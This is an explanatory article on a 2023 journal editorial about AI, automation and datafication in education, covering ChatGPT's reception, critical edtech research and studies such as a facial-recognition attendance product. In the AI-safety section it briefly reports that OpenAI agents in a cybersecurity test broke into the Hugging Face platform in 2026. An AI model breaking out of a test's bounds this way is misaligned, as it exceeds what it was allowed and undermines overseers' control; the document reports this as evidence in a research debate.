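# "Re-examining AI, automation and datafication in education": the 2023 editorial by Ben Williamson, Felicitas Macgilchrist and John Potter

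## The editors, their journal and the arrival of ChatGPT

"Re-examining AI, automation and datafication in education" is a five-page editorial by the researchers Ben Williamson, Felicitas Macgilchrist and John Potter. It opened the first 2023 issue of *Learning, Media and Technology*, the academic journal they edited together. They published it early that year, a few weeks after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. As the title indicates, the editors wanted to re-examine AI together with two longer-running changes in education, automation, which hands people's tasks to software, and datafication, which turns school life into data.

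The editorial connects a very new public debate to existing research, as its reference list shows. Of the 27 works cited, eleven are news articles, opinion pieces and blog posts published between mid-November 2022 and 11 January 2023. Twelve are articles from the editors' own journal, all finished before ChatGPT existed. The other four are slightly older pieces on language models, search engines and Google's plans for schools.

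Williamson works at the Centre for Research in Digital Education at the University of Edinburgh. The British lecturers' union UCU commissioned him to find out how far automation had reached into universities, which he did in *The Automatic University* (2020). He later co-edited a yearbook, *Digitalisation of education in the era of algorithms, automation and artificial intelligence* (2023). Macgilchrist became Professor of Digital Education and Schooling at Oldenburg, in Germany, in 2023. According to the University of Oldenburg's page *Prof. Dr. Felicitas Macgilchrist*, she previously headed a department at the Leibniz Institute for Educational Media in Braunschweig, and before that she spent six years teaching English and training teachers. She studies how people design the technical systems schools rely on, often by observing schools directly. Her article *Cruel optimism in edtech* (2018)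 is about companies whose handling of data inadvertently hinders educational equity. Potter was at the Institute of Education, University College London, when he co-wrote *Pandemic politics, pedagogies and practices* (2020), an earlier editorial on remote teaching. He is the longest-serving editor of the three. Williamson joined him in 2019 and Macgilchrist in 2021.

An editorial in a journal like this one introduces the articles in an issue and tells prospective authors what the editors would like to receive next. Williamson, Potter and Eynon (2019) were open about the second purpose in *New research problems and agendas in learning, media and technology*, where they called editing a journal "potentially agenda-setting". The 2023 editorial is best read as a statement of which questions deserve study. It reports no new experiment, so the evidence has to come from the articles.

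### The vocabulary

Datafication means turning what students and teachers do into digital data that people or programs can count, compare and act on. For example, a teacher might use a phone app to give a pupil a point for good behaviour. By the end of term, the school has a score for every child, where it used to have teachers' impressions. *Datafication of education* borrows a definition from the media scholar José van Dijck, who adds that such data allow "real-time tracking and predictive analysis". This matters for schools because a running score makes it tempting to predict a child's future scores.

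Automation means giving software a task or decision that a person used to handle, as when a homework program marks thirty quizzes overnight. Selwyn, Hillman and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Technologies and the Automation of Education*, describe "small acts" of automation that are built into everyday software and devices, each of which may look minor on its own. Automation and datafication also feed each other. The program that marks the quizzes records every answer, and a second program can use that record to decide what a pupil should practise next.

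Edtech, short for educational technology, means both the digital products that companies sell or give to schools and universities and the industry that makes them. A subscription app that tutors teenagers in mathematics is edtech. A platform is an online system, usually owned by a company, that a school uses to run its teaching, communication or administration. If a school uses Google's classroom software to set and collect homework and write to parents, that software is its platform, and switching suppliers would mean changing the way much of the school works.

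Two more terms, "language model" and "generative AI", became common outside the field only with ChatGPT. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT runs on one, so a pupil can ask it about the causes of the First World War and get back several connected paragraphs. Generative AI is the wider category of systems that produce new material on request. The University of Birmingham's *ChatGPT in education* lists audio, code, images, text and video among their outputs. An art teacher who types a description and receives a picture is also using generative AI.

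### What the journal wanted before 2023

The *Journal overview* of *Learning, Media and Technology* rules out how-to guides for the classroom, speculation about technology's future potential, and studies of one product in one institution with no wider context. It calls for work on the social, economic and political side of educational technology. Most of this work belongs to critical edtech research, which examines whose interests educational technology serves and what it changes, as well as whether it improves learning. *Critical EdTech Studies*, a symposium on the field, focuses on how products steer education through rules and business models that teachers cannot see.

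In 2019 the editors drew on this outlook to list nine subjects on which they hoped to receive articles. They thought most research on educational technology tries to solve problems and show "what works". They wanted research that finds problems, and they took the phrase "problem-posing" from the education philosopher Gert Biesta and his co-authors. Some of the subjects are methods, such as treating pupils as fellow researchers or analysing the traces that people leave online. Others are theoretical, including feminist approaches to studying whose experience a product's designers had in mind. The subjects closest to the 2023 editorial concern money and power: how edtech companies influence policy, what data their services produce and who uses them, and who funded the "learning science" that companies quote in support of their products.

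AI already appears in that list, in the entry on politics and economics. The editors objected to the common advice that schools should "robot-proof" their students for future jobs, because it treats automation as something schools can only prepare for. They called automation a major challenge for education systems but "deeply contested rather than inevitable". Data ethics frameworks were multiplying as a popular remedy, and the editors asked whether some of them were ethics-washing, a show of concern that helps a company avoid regulation.

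A year later, Williamson and Rebecca Eynon of the University of Oxford discussed AI more fully in their introduction to a special issue on the subject. In *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*, Williamson and Eynon (2020) argued that AI in education grew from four sources that later merged.

The oldest is academic research. Programs that tutor students go back to the 1960s and 1970s, and the field had its own international journal by 1989. Williamson and Eynon quote two researchers who wrote that year that "AI people" were uniquely placed to improve education. A consulting firm and the US Defense Department were funding the researchers' institute. Williamson and Eynon found the same ambition in the advocates of 2020, although the technology had changed from hand-written rules to systems that find patterns in large datasets.

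The edtech industry then took up the idea of personalised learning and sold it. The education publisher Pearson launched AIDA, a tutoring app that students pay for by subscription. In China, the homework company Yuanfudao raised $1 billion in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools. In the United States, philanthropies set up by the founders of Microsoft and Facebook were also paying for such software. Williamson and Eynon considered the philanthropies' claims for its effect on achievement and inequality highly contested.

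Google, Microsoft and Amazon entered education less visibly, by renting out computing power and ready-made AI tools that schools and smaller edtech firms build on. Amazon, for instance, advertised machine learning that would identify "at-risk" students and speed up grading. Williamson and Eynon thought that AI was reaching classrooms mostly through these background services, and much less through the automated tutors that attract attention. A school that depends on these services also depends on the company's judgment of which predictions are useful.

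The fourth source is government. Since the 1990s, ministries had been building data systems to check whether schools met their targets, and AI offered a way to do more with the data. In England, the school inspectorate Ofsted and a government-founded behavioural science unit developed an algorithm that could flag concerns in a school's records for inspectors to follow up.

This history is deliberately partial, and Williamson and Eynon called it a set of threads, not a full genealogy. They acknowledged that critical researchers, themselves included, had written a great deal about products, companies and risks but knew "very little" about how teachers and learners use AI systems from day to day. None of the learning scientists who build such systems wrote for the special issue, although its contributors discussed the scientists' work at length. Williamson and Eynon asked for long-term observation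 in classrooms, more contact with the philosophy of education, and conversation with the builders. They also pointed out that pupils can hardly refuse a system their school has adopted, so consent means less in school than it does for an adult choosing an app.

The 2023 editorial does not cite this earlier one, so any link between them comes from comparing the two. Some of the comparison holds up well. A school that used ChatGPT in January 2023 depended on a system that an outside company ran and could alter at will, as Williamson and Eynon had described. The 2023 references also include Williamson's 2021 article about Google's dominance in classrooms. But the 2020 editorial's examples of AI are systems that sort, score, predict and recommend, and none of them writes a pupil's essay.

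The pandemic sharpened the interest in edtech funding. *Covid-19 controversies and critical research in digital education*, a 2021 editorial by Williamson, Macgilchrist and Potter, opened with reports that venture capital funds had put more than $16 billion into edtech in 2020. The editors wrote that investors sought profit and also had a vision of how the world should learn.

Later in 2021 Macgilchrist published an essay in the journal on what makes a study of edtech "critical", a word the journal's editors used constantly. In the long extracts that the blogger Doug Belshaw reproduces in *The art of not being governed like that and at that cost*, she is uneasy with criticism that only finds fault. She suggests that critical work raises questions and unsettles existing convictions. She also draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom a critic assembles things rather than simply debunking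 them, and her examples include research on fairer ways of handling data. She makes room for speculation too, by which she means imagining other futures to see how arbitrary present arrangements are, rather than forecasting. Belshaw's title is a phrase of Michel Foucault's that she uses to draw the essay together. In this sense, critical researchers ask how people are currently governed, how that shapes what counts as good teaching, and what the alternatives might be.

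If a researcher who takes the essay seriously shows that a product is intrusive or biased, she must also explain what a school might do instead.

### Six weeks, from release to editorial

Alarm about AI-written essays slightly predates ChatGPT. The editors cite a column by Rob Reich that *The Guardian* published on 28 November 2022, under a headline about whether everyone would become a cheat now that AI could write students' essays. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November, and the press instantly hailed it as world-changing, as Leaver and Srdarov (2023) recall in *ChatGPT Isn't Magic*. According to Eysenbach (2023), in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, the chatbot had more than 100 million users in January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

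Universities reacted within days. On 5 December, a University of Portsmouth (2022) blog published a post that named ChatGPT as co-writer. Its human author wondered whether it was still reasonable to assess students by essay when an app could "spit out" the essay for them, and whether crediting the chatbot as an author meant anything. The writer disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed "assistive computation" instead. The writer also mentioned that teachers could use the tool, a point that got much less attention elsewhere. Creelman (2023), who blogs about educational technology, looked back over the coverage in January and found that the media had focused mainly on cheating.

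An essay on the website of NORRAG, a network concerned with international education policy, concedes "some truth" to the obsession with plagiarism, because students could easily generate passable work and the software meant to detect machine-written text was unreliable. Teachers therefore had to rethink their syllabuses, marking criteria and honesty rules. Many did so with heavier workloads than before, soon after the upheaval of pandemic teaching. Headlines on the death of the essay tended to leave out this labour.

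They also left out the history of technology in education. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, pointed out in *This was not written by ChatGPT* that researchers had worked on AI in education for more than forty years and that companies had been putting it into schools for over a decade, while the general public hardly noticed. Dixon (2023), in *Don't panic (yet)*, compared the furore with earlier reactions to new technology in education. The sudden attention gave the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology*, whose contributors had spent years studying these little-noticed systems, an obvious occasion to write.

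On 3 January 2023 the education news site Chalkbeat reported that New York City's education department had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. *Application of artificial intelligence chatbots, including ChatGPT, in education* mentions the block alongside the worry that pupils who hand over their writing or coding to chatbots will learn less. The block covered only the department's own equipment, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on a phone with a data plan. The University of Birmingham post makes a similar complaint about universities, where banning such tools "feels both authoritarian and very difficult to achieve in practice".

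On 11 January, *Time* published an article by Lipman and Distler under a headline opposing school bans on access to ChatGPT. The article is the latest dated item in the editorial's reference list, so the editors were still working on their text six weeks after the chatbot's release, when the dispute over bans was barely a week old.

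## What the editorial asks about generative AI

The works on generative AI in the editorial's reference list raise questions about how far anyone can trust the text it produces, whose language and values it reproduces, who does the work behind it, and which companies control it. This section is based on that list, not the editorial's text. A citation alone does not show what the editors took from a work or whether they agreed with it, so the arguments below are the cited authors' own.

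### Fluent text and true text

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a warning about ever larger language models. They objected to the energy used in training and to datasets too big for anyone to check. Their best-known passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random within set probabilities. The model generates one likely word after another, and nothing in that process checks the finished sentence against the facts. News reports linked the paper to Google's dismissal of Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, according to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender.

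When the four wrote the paper in 2020, most language models were parts of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one component produced several possible wordings for a sound and the language model ranked them by likelihood, so the content still came from the speaker. Bender recalls in the interview that the passage on machine-written text felt like "thin ice", because the authors doubted that people would want much of it. They did foresee that readers would assume such text came from someone accountable for it. The paper is therefore a reasonable source on how these models produce text and why readers trust it too much, but it contains no evidence about chatbots in schools.

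Critics also dispute its claim about meaning. Bender argues that people always experience the form of language together with its meaning, whereas a model's training data are only sequences of letters. The critics reply that a model may have to represent something of the world to predict text well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal representation of the board. Knowing that a model was trained only on form is therefore not enough to tell what it represents.

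In a post on 6 December 2022, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical argument. They called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" that could still be "amazingly useful". They took the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to produce plausible text, so its wrong answers looked much like its right ones. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was useful when users can easily check the result, as programmers can by running the code, or when truth does not matter, as in fiction. A French teacher, for example, can safely ask for ten sentences in the past tense because she will spot a bad one, but her pupils, who are still learning to recognise mistakes, are less able to do so.

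*Bullshit Universities*, a later paper, applies the same idea to teaching. It argues that the nature of AI output makes it "profoundly misguided" to replace human teachers, and that the history of automation elsewhere makes it naive to expect AI only to assist them. More reliable output would weaken the first argument but may strengthen the second, since it would give employers more reason to replace teachers.

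Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and similar material to summarise research and write encyclopedia-style articles. Users soon got it to invent papers, some credited to real scientists, and to produce an article on the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, as Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review*. The episode is good evidence that training on reliable sources did not make a model of that period reliable. ChatGPT had the same fault, yet the public embraced it. Galactica probably fared worse partly because Meta had advertised it as a research tool to scientists, who check references.

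These judgments concern the systems of late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT answered from its training and could not look anything up. The AI testing organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time at some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Models still make things up, but some do so far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), was 4%. "Bullshit generator" is now a poor description of the whole technology, but pupils who ask a chatbot for facts still have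 reason to care which model they are using.

### One answer instead of a search

The editors also cite *Situating Search* (2022), in which Chirag Shah and Bender argue against replacing search engines with language models. Their objection would hold even if the models' answers were mostly right. Someone who talks to a librarian, or opens several links from a results page, sees where each claim comes from and often realises that the original question needs changing. A chatbot skips those steps by returning a single answer.

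In the interview, Bender and colleagues discuss a case where this matters for children. For a time, a Google search for when "people" came to America returned the first European colony, while the same search with "humans" returned an anthropological estimate of about 33,000 years ago. Neither result mentioned the traditional Native American view that their peoples have been there since time immemorial. Bender asks what the first answer teaches an Indigenous child and that child's classmates. Google had taken the text from web pages, so a language model did not cause the problem, but the example does support the narrower point that a single answer hides the choice behind it. Chatbots that search the web and link to their sources now partly address this objection, at least for pupils who open the links.

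Defenders of chatbots in education often respond to criticism by asking whether human teachers are any better. Kyungmee Lee, one of Bender's interviewers, says she hears this whenever she questions the use of AI as a tutor or helper. Bender calls the comparison a false equivalence. If a teacher gives a wrong answer, others can ask where it came from and what to do about it. If a teacher has no time to answer, Bender sees an argument for more resources, and she doubts that a confident machine answer is better than waiting, asking a friend or trying the library. She tells her own teaching assistants that "I don't know" is a good reply, because the class can then work out how to find the answer. This is a plausible account of good teaching, but she offers no data on whether pupils in overcrowded classes, many of whom may face long waits, learn more by waiting.

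### Whose language, whose work

Jill Walker Rettberg, who studies digital culture at the University of Bergen, wrote in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "multilingual but monocultural". A system can write good Norwegian and still reflect the assumptions of the mostly English text it was trained on, and of the people who rated its answers during training. Schools will find this harder to notice than bad grammar because the writing is fluent. Rettberg's post was an early observation by an expert user and did not measure how often this happens.

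Lee says many people in South Korea welcome AI translation as their first real access to the world's knowledge, and she finds that the sharpest critics of AI as a colonising force often come from former colonial powers. Bender replies that translation is a special case because researchers can test it for a given pair of languages and know some of its typical mistakes, such as dropping a "not". Nobody can test general chatbots, which Gebru calls "everything machines", on all the things people might ask of them. Bender would still like translation software to show users how uncertain its translations are.

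The editors cite a 2022 study by Carlo Perrotta, Neil Selwyn and Carrie Ewin of the human work involved in GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. The researchers recorded one person using a GPT-based writing tool and collected that person's reactions, including frustration. They argue that the technology draws on human labour twice. Its makers train it on what people have already written, and then each user has to interpret the output, steer it and put up with its failures. They call the users' part "affective labour" because it takes feeling and patience as well as skill. The "intimate moderation" in their title refers to this everyday effort by users, not to the work of paid content moderators.

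A case study of one writer can show that such work exists, but not how much of it a teacher would have to do. Macgilchrist and colleagues had reached a similar view after following pupils in Grades 9 and 10 of an ordinary high school for a year. In *From Automation to Symmation* (Wagener-Böck, Macgilchrist and colleagues, 2022), they concluded that automation "needs to be 'done'" by students and teachers, and proposed the word "symmation", from the Greek for "with", for what people and machines produce together. Their article came out a month before ChatGPT, and the editorial does not cite it. The same reasoning applies to a generated worksheet. Someone has to read it, correct it and fit it to the class, and whether this takes less time than writing one depends on how good the first version is.

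The 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote is the wrong source on the paid labour behind chatbots. She says that she and her co-authors missed both the exploitative conditions of the workers who label data and what she calls the "data theft" on which the industry came to rely. AI companies generally maintain that training on published work is lawful, and some of their leaders have said that the business could not survive if they had to pay for that work or ask permission.

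### Google was already in the classroom

In a 2021 *Fast Company* article, Williamson argued that Google's plans for AI in education made its dominance in classrooms "more alarming". A company that already runs a school's platform can add AI in an update, so teachers may find a new feature that nobody at the school chose. Bender and her interviewers make the same complaint about Microsoft Office. When Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers, calls AI a solution in search of a problem, Bender corrects him, saying that the people selling the solution are the ones searching.

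ChatGPT, however, spread in the opposite direction. Pupils and teachers opened accounts on their own, and institutions such as New York City's education department then responded by blocking it. The *Fast Company* article therefore explains little about the first six weeks. It is more useful for understanding what came next, when companies built chatbots into products that schools already had. Williamson continued the theme of public control in *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024).

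### Gebru and the dispute over AI safety

On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, *Wired* published an article by Gebru headlined "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them believe that very capable AI could escape human control and even end humanity, and the movement's donors have funded much of the research on preventing this. One of the largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just lost his fortune in the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

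Gebru argued that this money was making matters worse, because donors who feared a dangerous AI had backed organisations that promised to build a safe one first, and those organisations then joined the race to build larger models. The models were already doing harm through biased output, the use of other people's work without consent and badly paid data labelling. In her view, talk of a future catastrophe drew attention and funds away from the people suffering these harms. She wanted support for smaller groups that build tools for a specific purpose with the communities that will use them.

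The article is the editorial's direct link to a long quarrel between researchers in "AI ethics", who mostly study present harms, and those in "AI safety", who mostly study loss of control over AI. The reference list contains no work by a safety researcher, so readers who follow up the references will find the accusation but no reply to it.

Safety researchers reply that their argument, that people may fail to control systems more capable than themselves, does not depend on who funds it. Many who accept it have no connection with effective altruism, and many oppose the race between companies as strongly as Gebru does. They see no need to choose between present and future harms, since independent testing and legal liability would help with both. Gebru's point about funding is harder to answer. Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of safety research, were early investors in the AI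 company Anthropic. Defenders of such investments say the leading companies should include cautious ones, but critics, including some safety researchers, say each new competitor speeds up the race.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of them had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The incident supports the safety researchers' claim that loss of control is a real problem, but it doesn't show how funders should divide money between that problem and the harms Gebru described.

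Critics of the movement later criticized a wider set of ideas. At an event that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a speaker explains an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that the critics see behind the race. They include effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The history may be right, but an idea's origins are weak evidence about whether the danger exists.

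Education researchers disagree about this too. In *The future of AI in education*, a working paper, Arran Hamilton, Dylan Wiliam and John Hattie took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. On the blog of the British Educational Research Association (BERA), one writer objected that their recommendations relied on a "speculative assumption" that such AI was imminent, and called their proposal for global regulation "wishful thinking, perhaps". The writer thought that this kind of hype pushes educators into treating disruption as inevitable, but also credited it with reviving debate about what education is for.

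## The studies of data and automation that the editorial introduced

The twelve journal articles in the editorial's reference list deal mostly with technology that schools and universities already had, or that companies were trying to sell them, before ChatGPT. Five of them, by Rahm, Nemorin and colleagues, Cone, Pangrazio and colleagues, and Selwyn, Campbell and Andrejevic, have page numbers from the same issue as the editorial. The other seven almost certainly appeared there too, because the five leave gaps totalling 98 pages, or fourteen for each of the seven, before the next issue starts on page 181, according to the journal's list of special issues. The editorial's own issue is not on that list, so the editors were probably drawing a common subject out of articles submitted separately. Some had been online since 2021.

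### What people expected of automation

In 2020, Williamson and Eynon asked for histories of AI in education. Rahm (2023) responded with one, *Education, automation and AI*, that centres on Sweden between 1955 and 1997. Rahm studied policies, speeches, public reports, course materials and educational broadcasts to find out what the authorities wanted ordinary citizens to learn about computers.

In the 1950s, politicians and unions expected automation to bring higher wages and a lot of free time, and they wanted education to prepare people for both. By the 1970s, many Swedes feared that computers would mainly serve employers and the state. In 1978, 100,000 of them took a trade union course that encouraged them to examine how technology had affected working conditions and control over their work. In the 1980s, the government offered every citizen free computer training, at a time when people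 who objected to computers seemed backward. In the 1990s, the state subsidised home computers, and 20–30% of Swedes took up the offer.

Rahm argues that policymakers repeatedly described technical change as a force of its own and then relied on education to deal with it. The union course is the exception, because union members learned about computers in order to change how employers used them. Sweden had strong unions and an unusually active state, so other countries might struggle to repeat a course on that scale. Rahm's history is about educating the public, mostly adults, and has little to do with AI in classrooms. Policy papers are good evidence of officials' expectations, but they cannot show what people learned.

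Nemorin, Vlachidis and colleagues (2022), in *AI hyped?*, studied more recent promises. Between January 2019 and June 2021 they analysed 143 public documents, up to 818 pages long, on AI, education and international development. The documents came from governments, companies, charities, academics and bodies such as UNESCO. The researchers used software to find passages where AI appeared near words such as "education", then read the relevant documents closely.

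Much of what Nemorin and colleagues found was about power and money. The World Economic Forum wrote about AI as part of a contest with China and described India's datasets as an asset for the West. Technology companies were entering education in poorer countries through partnerships with governments. The number of ethics guidelines was growing, but most came from Europe and the United States, and few had any means of enforcement. In one report, Microsoft pointed out that shops using AI can learn within 24 hours how moving a product affects sales, and suggested that education systems should see the effects of new teaching strategies just as quickly. Nemorin and colleagues object that this treats pupils like shoppers. The comparison is clumsy, but many teachers would also like to know sooner whether a lesson has worked.

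The researchers conclude that rigorous, sustained evidence of practical benefits from AI in education was "limited". They read policy papers and brochures, which they chose partly because these were available, and did not systematically review trials. Their conclusion is therefore an informed judgment about the evidence in 2021, and is less well supported than their account of what the documents contain.

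### A register taken by camera

Sellers of AI assistants often promised to free teachers from chores such as recording attendance. Selwyn, Campbell and Andrejevic investigated an Australian start-up that wanted to automate this chore with facial recognition. They call its product AutoRoll, a pseudonym. Their article in the journal traces how the founders designed the product around their own idea of school life and revised it when other people objected. A book chapter from the same investigation, Neil Selwyn's *Less Work for Teacher?* (2022), describes the technology and teachers' reactions. The evidence consists of patents, developers' blogs, marketing material and interviews, with no observation of the system in a classroom.

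AutoRoll uses a small device on the classroom wall that receives video from high-resolution cameras. The developers thought a large room would need at least three cameras. The device picks out the features of each face and tries to match them to a pupil. In the version the technical lead described, it sent any face it could not identify to Rekognition, Amazon's online image-recognition service. Any such system also needs a named picture of every pupil to compare with the video. Data Smart Schools' *Facial recognition and facial detection in schools* (2019) warns that reusing ordinary school photographs for this purpose casts doubt on the consent families originally gave.

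The software then determines which of the expected pupils are in the room and fills in the register. The teacher logs in, confirms that the entries are right and submits them, and so remains responsible for a record that someone else's system produced. In 2021, Selwyn and colleagues had asked more generally how far teachers should answer for automated systems they barely understand, and noted that people in medicine sometimes trust such systems too much. Teachers may well do the same, and stop checking the entries after confirming many correct registers.

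The company claimed that taking the register by hand could take up two and a half hours of every pupil's lessons a week. In a school with 25 to 30 lessons a week, that comes to five or six minutes per lesson. One founder estimated that marking the digital register takes two or three minutes, during which the class gets rowdy and needs another five minutes to settle. Most of the claimed saving therefore depends on classes getting rowdy, and Selwyn reports no measurements to support the claim.

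Teachers and union officials objected that the founders had misunderstood the task. Calling the register lets a teacher greet each child, notice who sounds upset and, in a new job, learn the names. If a pupil is absent, the others often explain why. One interviewee said that a teacher might wait ten minutes before taking the register so that a child who was having troubles, and was often late, would not be marked late again, but a system that records attendance in the first minute removes that option.

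This is a persuasive account of what good teachers do with a dull routine, although the same interviewees admitted that some teachers just get it over with. There is also a case for the camera's strictness, because schools have a legal duty to keep the register and teachers may make exceptions for some pupils but not others.

The union's representatives also expected extra work, because someone at the school would have to restart and reset the equipment. One of them called this "just another job for somebody in the school to do". This was a forecast by people who already disliked the idea. Firmer evidence comes from a simpler product, an attendance app at a school called Brookdale. Data Smart Schools' *The behind-the-scenes work of producing school data (part 1)* (2020) reports that parents and office staff there ended up duplicating effort.

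Parents, journalists and local policymakers resisted AutoRoll's first trials, and one state's education minister temporarily halted facial recognition in government schools. The company responded by redesigning its devices to recognise faces themselves and store no images, which made the product more expensive and harder to export. Selwyn does not say clearly whether the redesign also ended the use of Amazon's service for unfamiliar faces.

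The redesign addressed privacy but not the complaint that schools did not need the product. A government privacy official told the researchers that facial recognition was unnecessary for this purpose. In Sweden, the data protection authority fined a school in 2019 for using it to track attendance. According to an article on the software company NetSupport's website, the authority considered the method disproportionate and found that the school had not carried out the required impact assessment. The case also raised doubts about whether pupils can freely consent to something their school asks of them. In the AutoRoll case, all the effective objections came from adults. Only a few schools had adopted the product.

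### The work of keeping platforms running

Few schools wanted AutoRoll, but Pangrazio, Selwyn and Cumbo (2023), in *A patchwork of platforms*, studied the systems that schools relied on. They looked in depth at three contrasting secondary schools in Australia and asked why digital technology kept complicating school life when its sellers promised to simplify it. The three schools had collections of products that they had added bit by bit, often with compromises. Other researchers, by contrast, had written about the "platformatised" school as if one company's system ran everything.

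Many of these products could not exchange data with each other, and their commercial designs did not always fit what the schools needed. Staff had to maintain and repair the connections. An IT director quoted in Data Smart Schools' *Data infrastructures … are schools being sold short?* (2020) described the job as "firefighting", with little time left for maintenance. Three schools are too few to show how common this is, but the problem arises because different companies design their products without regard to each other, which is hardly unique to these schools.

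A later study, *From a 'patchwork of platforms' to the platformized school?* (2026), suggests that schools may be replacing the patchwork with a single system. It follows two schools that were turning to one system for nearly everything, from pupils' learning to staff expenses, with Microsoft's as the leading example. Staff no longer have to move data between products by hand, but the school becomes dependent on one company, and many teachers can then use only the tools inside its system. The researcher also found that large companies have an advantage because they can more easily afford to meet schools' legal and security requirements. Adopting a single system, the most obvious remedy for the problem that Pangrazio and colleagues identified, therefore strengthens the companies that critical researchers already worried about.

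Teachers have to keep platforms running while they teach. Cone (2021), in *The platform classroom*, analysed two episodes from fieldwork in a Danish primary school that used platforms for communication with parents, administration, lesson content and monitoring pupils. In one maths lesson, the children used a program that adapts its exercises to each pupil's answers. Some got stuck, others raced ahead, and a few went off to the toilets. The teacher went from child to child fixing log-ins and faults, and spent the time helping with the program instead of the maths. Pupils also get stuck and wander off in lessons without computers, and two episodes cannot establish whether things improve once a class knows the software. But they show why a company's estimate of the time its software saves should count the time teachers spend running it in class.

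### Prediction, nudging and fairness

Universities had also been buying predictive analytics systems, which use past data to estimate how a student will do and to prompt action. If a first-year student stops logging in to the course website, for example, the software may alert an adviser to get in touch. Smithers wrote about these systems in the article "Predictive Analytics and the Creation of the Permanent Present". Selwyn and colleagues were also concerned with time, and argued that predictive systems encourage institutions to act on what may happen next without understanding what happened before. In the example above, the software can detect that the student has stopped logging in, but someone still has to find out whether the reason is illness, a new job or a bad choice of course.

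An early alert can still be useful, provided that the adviser makes the decision and has some help to offer. But many universities bought the software before they had established whether alerts improve results. *The efficacy of learning analytics interventions in higher education*, a research review by Sonderlund, Hughes and Smith, found that institutions around the world were adopting such programmes with little evidence that they worked.

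The six remaining articles take up related questions. Decuypere and Hartong write about nudging in education, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick a particular one. Sahlgren considers how data-driven education changes ideas of fairness and accountability. Hillman discusses a new form of governance for education data that would bring together technical, ethical, educational and social questions. Zembylas looks for ways to resist digital neo-colonialism when universities use AI in teaching, a concern close to that of Nemorin and colleagues. Thompson and Prinsloo explore how people in universities might "return the data gaze" by examining the systems used to examine them. Robinson writes about the chat platform Discord as a place for informal learning, including who makes and enforces the rules there.

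### What carries over to generative AI

None of these studies could test ChatGPT, so their relevance to it depends on how similar the circumstances are. The circumstances are most similar when a school buys generative AI from a company. Selwyn and colleagues had asked what happens to an institution's records when it changes supplier, who knows enough to end the contract, and whether anyone can really "uninstall" the system. A head teacher could ask a company selling a chatbot the same questions. The 2026 study of single platforms is a practical reason to ask them early, because teachers at a school that has moved everything to one supplier may have no other chatbot to use. These arguments are about contracts and market power, so they apply however good the AI becomes.

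The findings about hidden work apply less directly to generative AI. People will have to check what a chatbot produces, just as they had to look after the older systems. But a teacher can verify AutoRoll's register by glancing round the room, whereas checking a generated worksheet means reading all of it and knowing the subject. Studies of attendance software and data systems cannot establish whether generative AI saves teachers more work than it creates, so that question needs trials of generative AI itself.

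The comparison is weakest for a chatbot that pupils choose for themselves. AutoRoll's critics could reasonably say that outsiders had invented a problem and then sold schools the solution. That criticism is harder to make of ChatGPT, because many of its users signed up without a school's prompting and presumably found some use for it. They also decide what to ask for, whereas AutoRoll's designers decided in advance what a register was for. Pupils can close a chatbot they find useless, but they cannot opt out of being seen by cameras in their classroom.

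That freedom makes public control harder. A minister could stop AutoRoll in government schools because the schools were the customers. New York City's block on ChatGPT did not reach pupils' own phones, and a school may never find out what its pupils have typed into a private account. Of the twelve articles, Robinson's study of Discord is probably the closest to this situation, since it deals with learning on a platform outside formal education. Most of the others are about systems that an institution has chosen for its pupils and staff. Those articles become relevant again when a teacher sets homework that requires the school's chatbot, because the pupil is then no longer free to close it.

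## Objections, evidence on teachers' work, and the editors' later views

In 2024 Williamson argued that generative AI would give teachers more work and take some decisions away from them. Other people in the field thought critics like him were unfair to the technology and to those who build and test it. The dispute also matters to schools, which have to decide whether to buy AI now or wait.

### More work or less

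*Time for a Pause*, a policy brief that Williamson and colleagues published in March 2024, used the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as an example. The American non-profit Khan Academy built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and promised teachers that "your evenings are yours again". But Khan Academy advised users to check the chatbot's answers against textbooks, and it limited pupils' time with the chatbot because long conversations were more likely to go wrong. Williamson and colleagues concluded that teachers would have to learn the product's limits, show pupils how to question it and catch its mistakes. They expected such tools to create new burdens even where they removed old ones. They based this forecast largely on the product's own warnings, not on measurements of teachers' hours.

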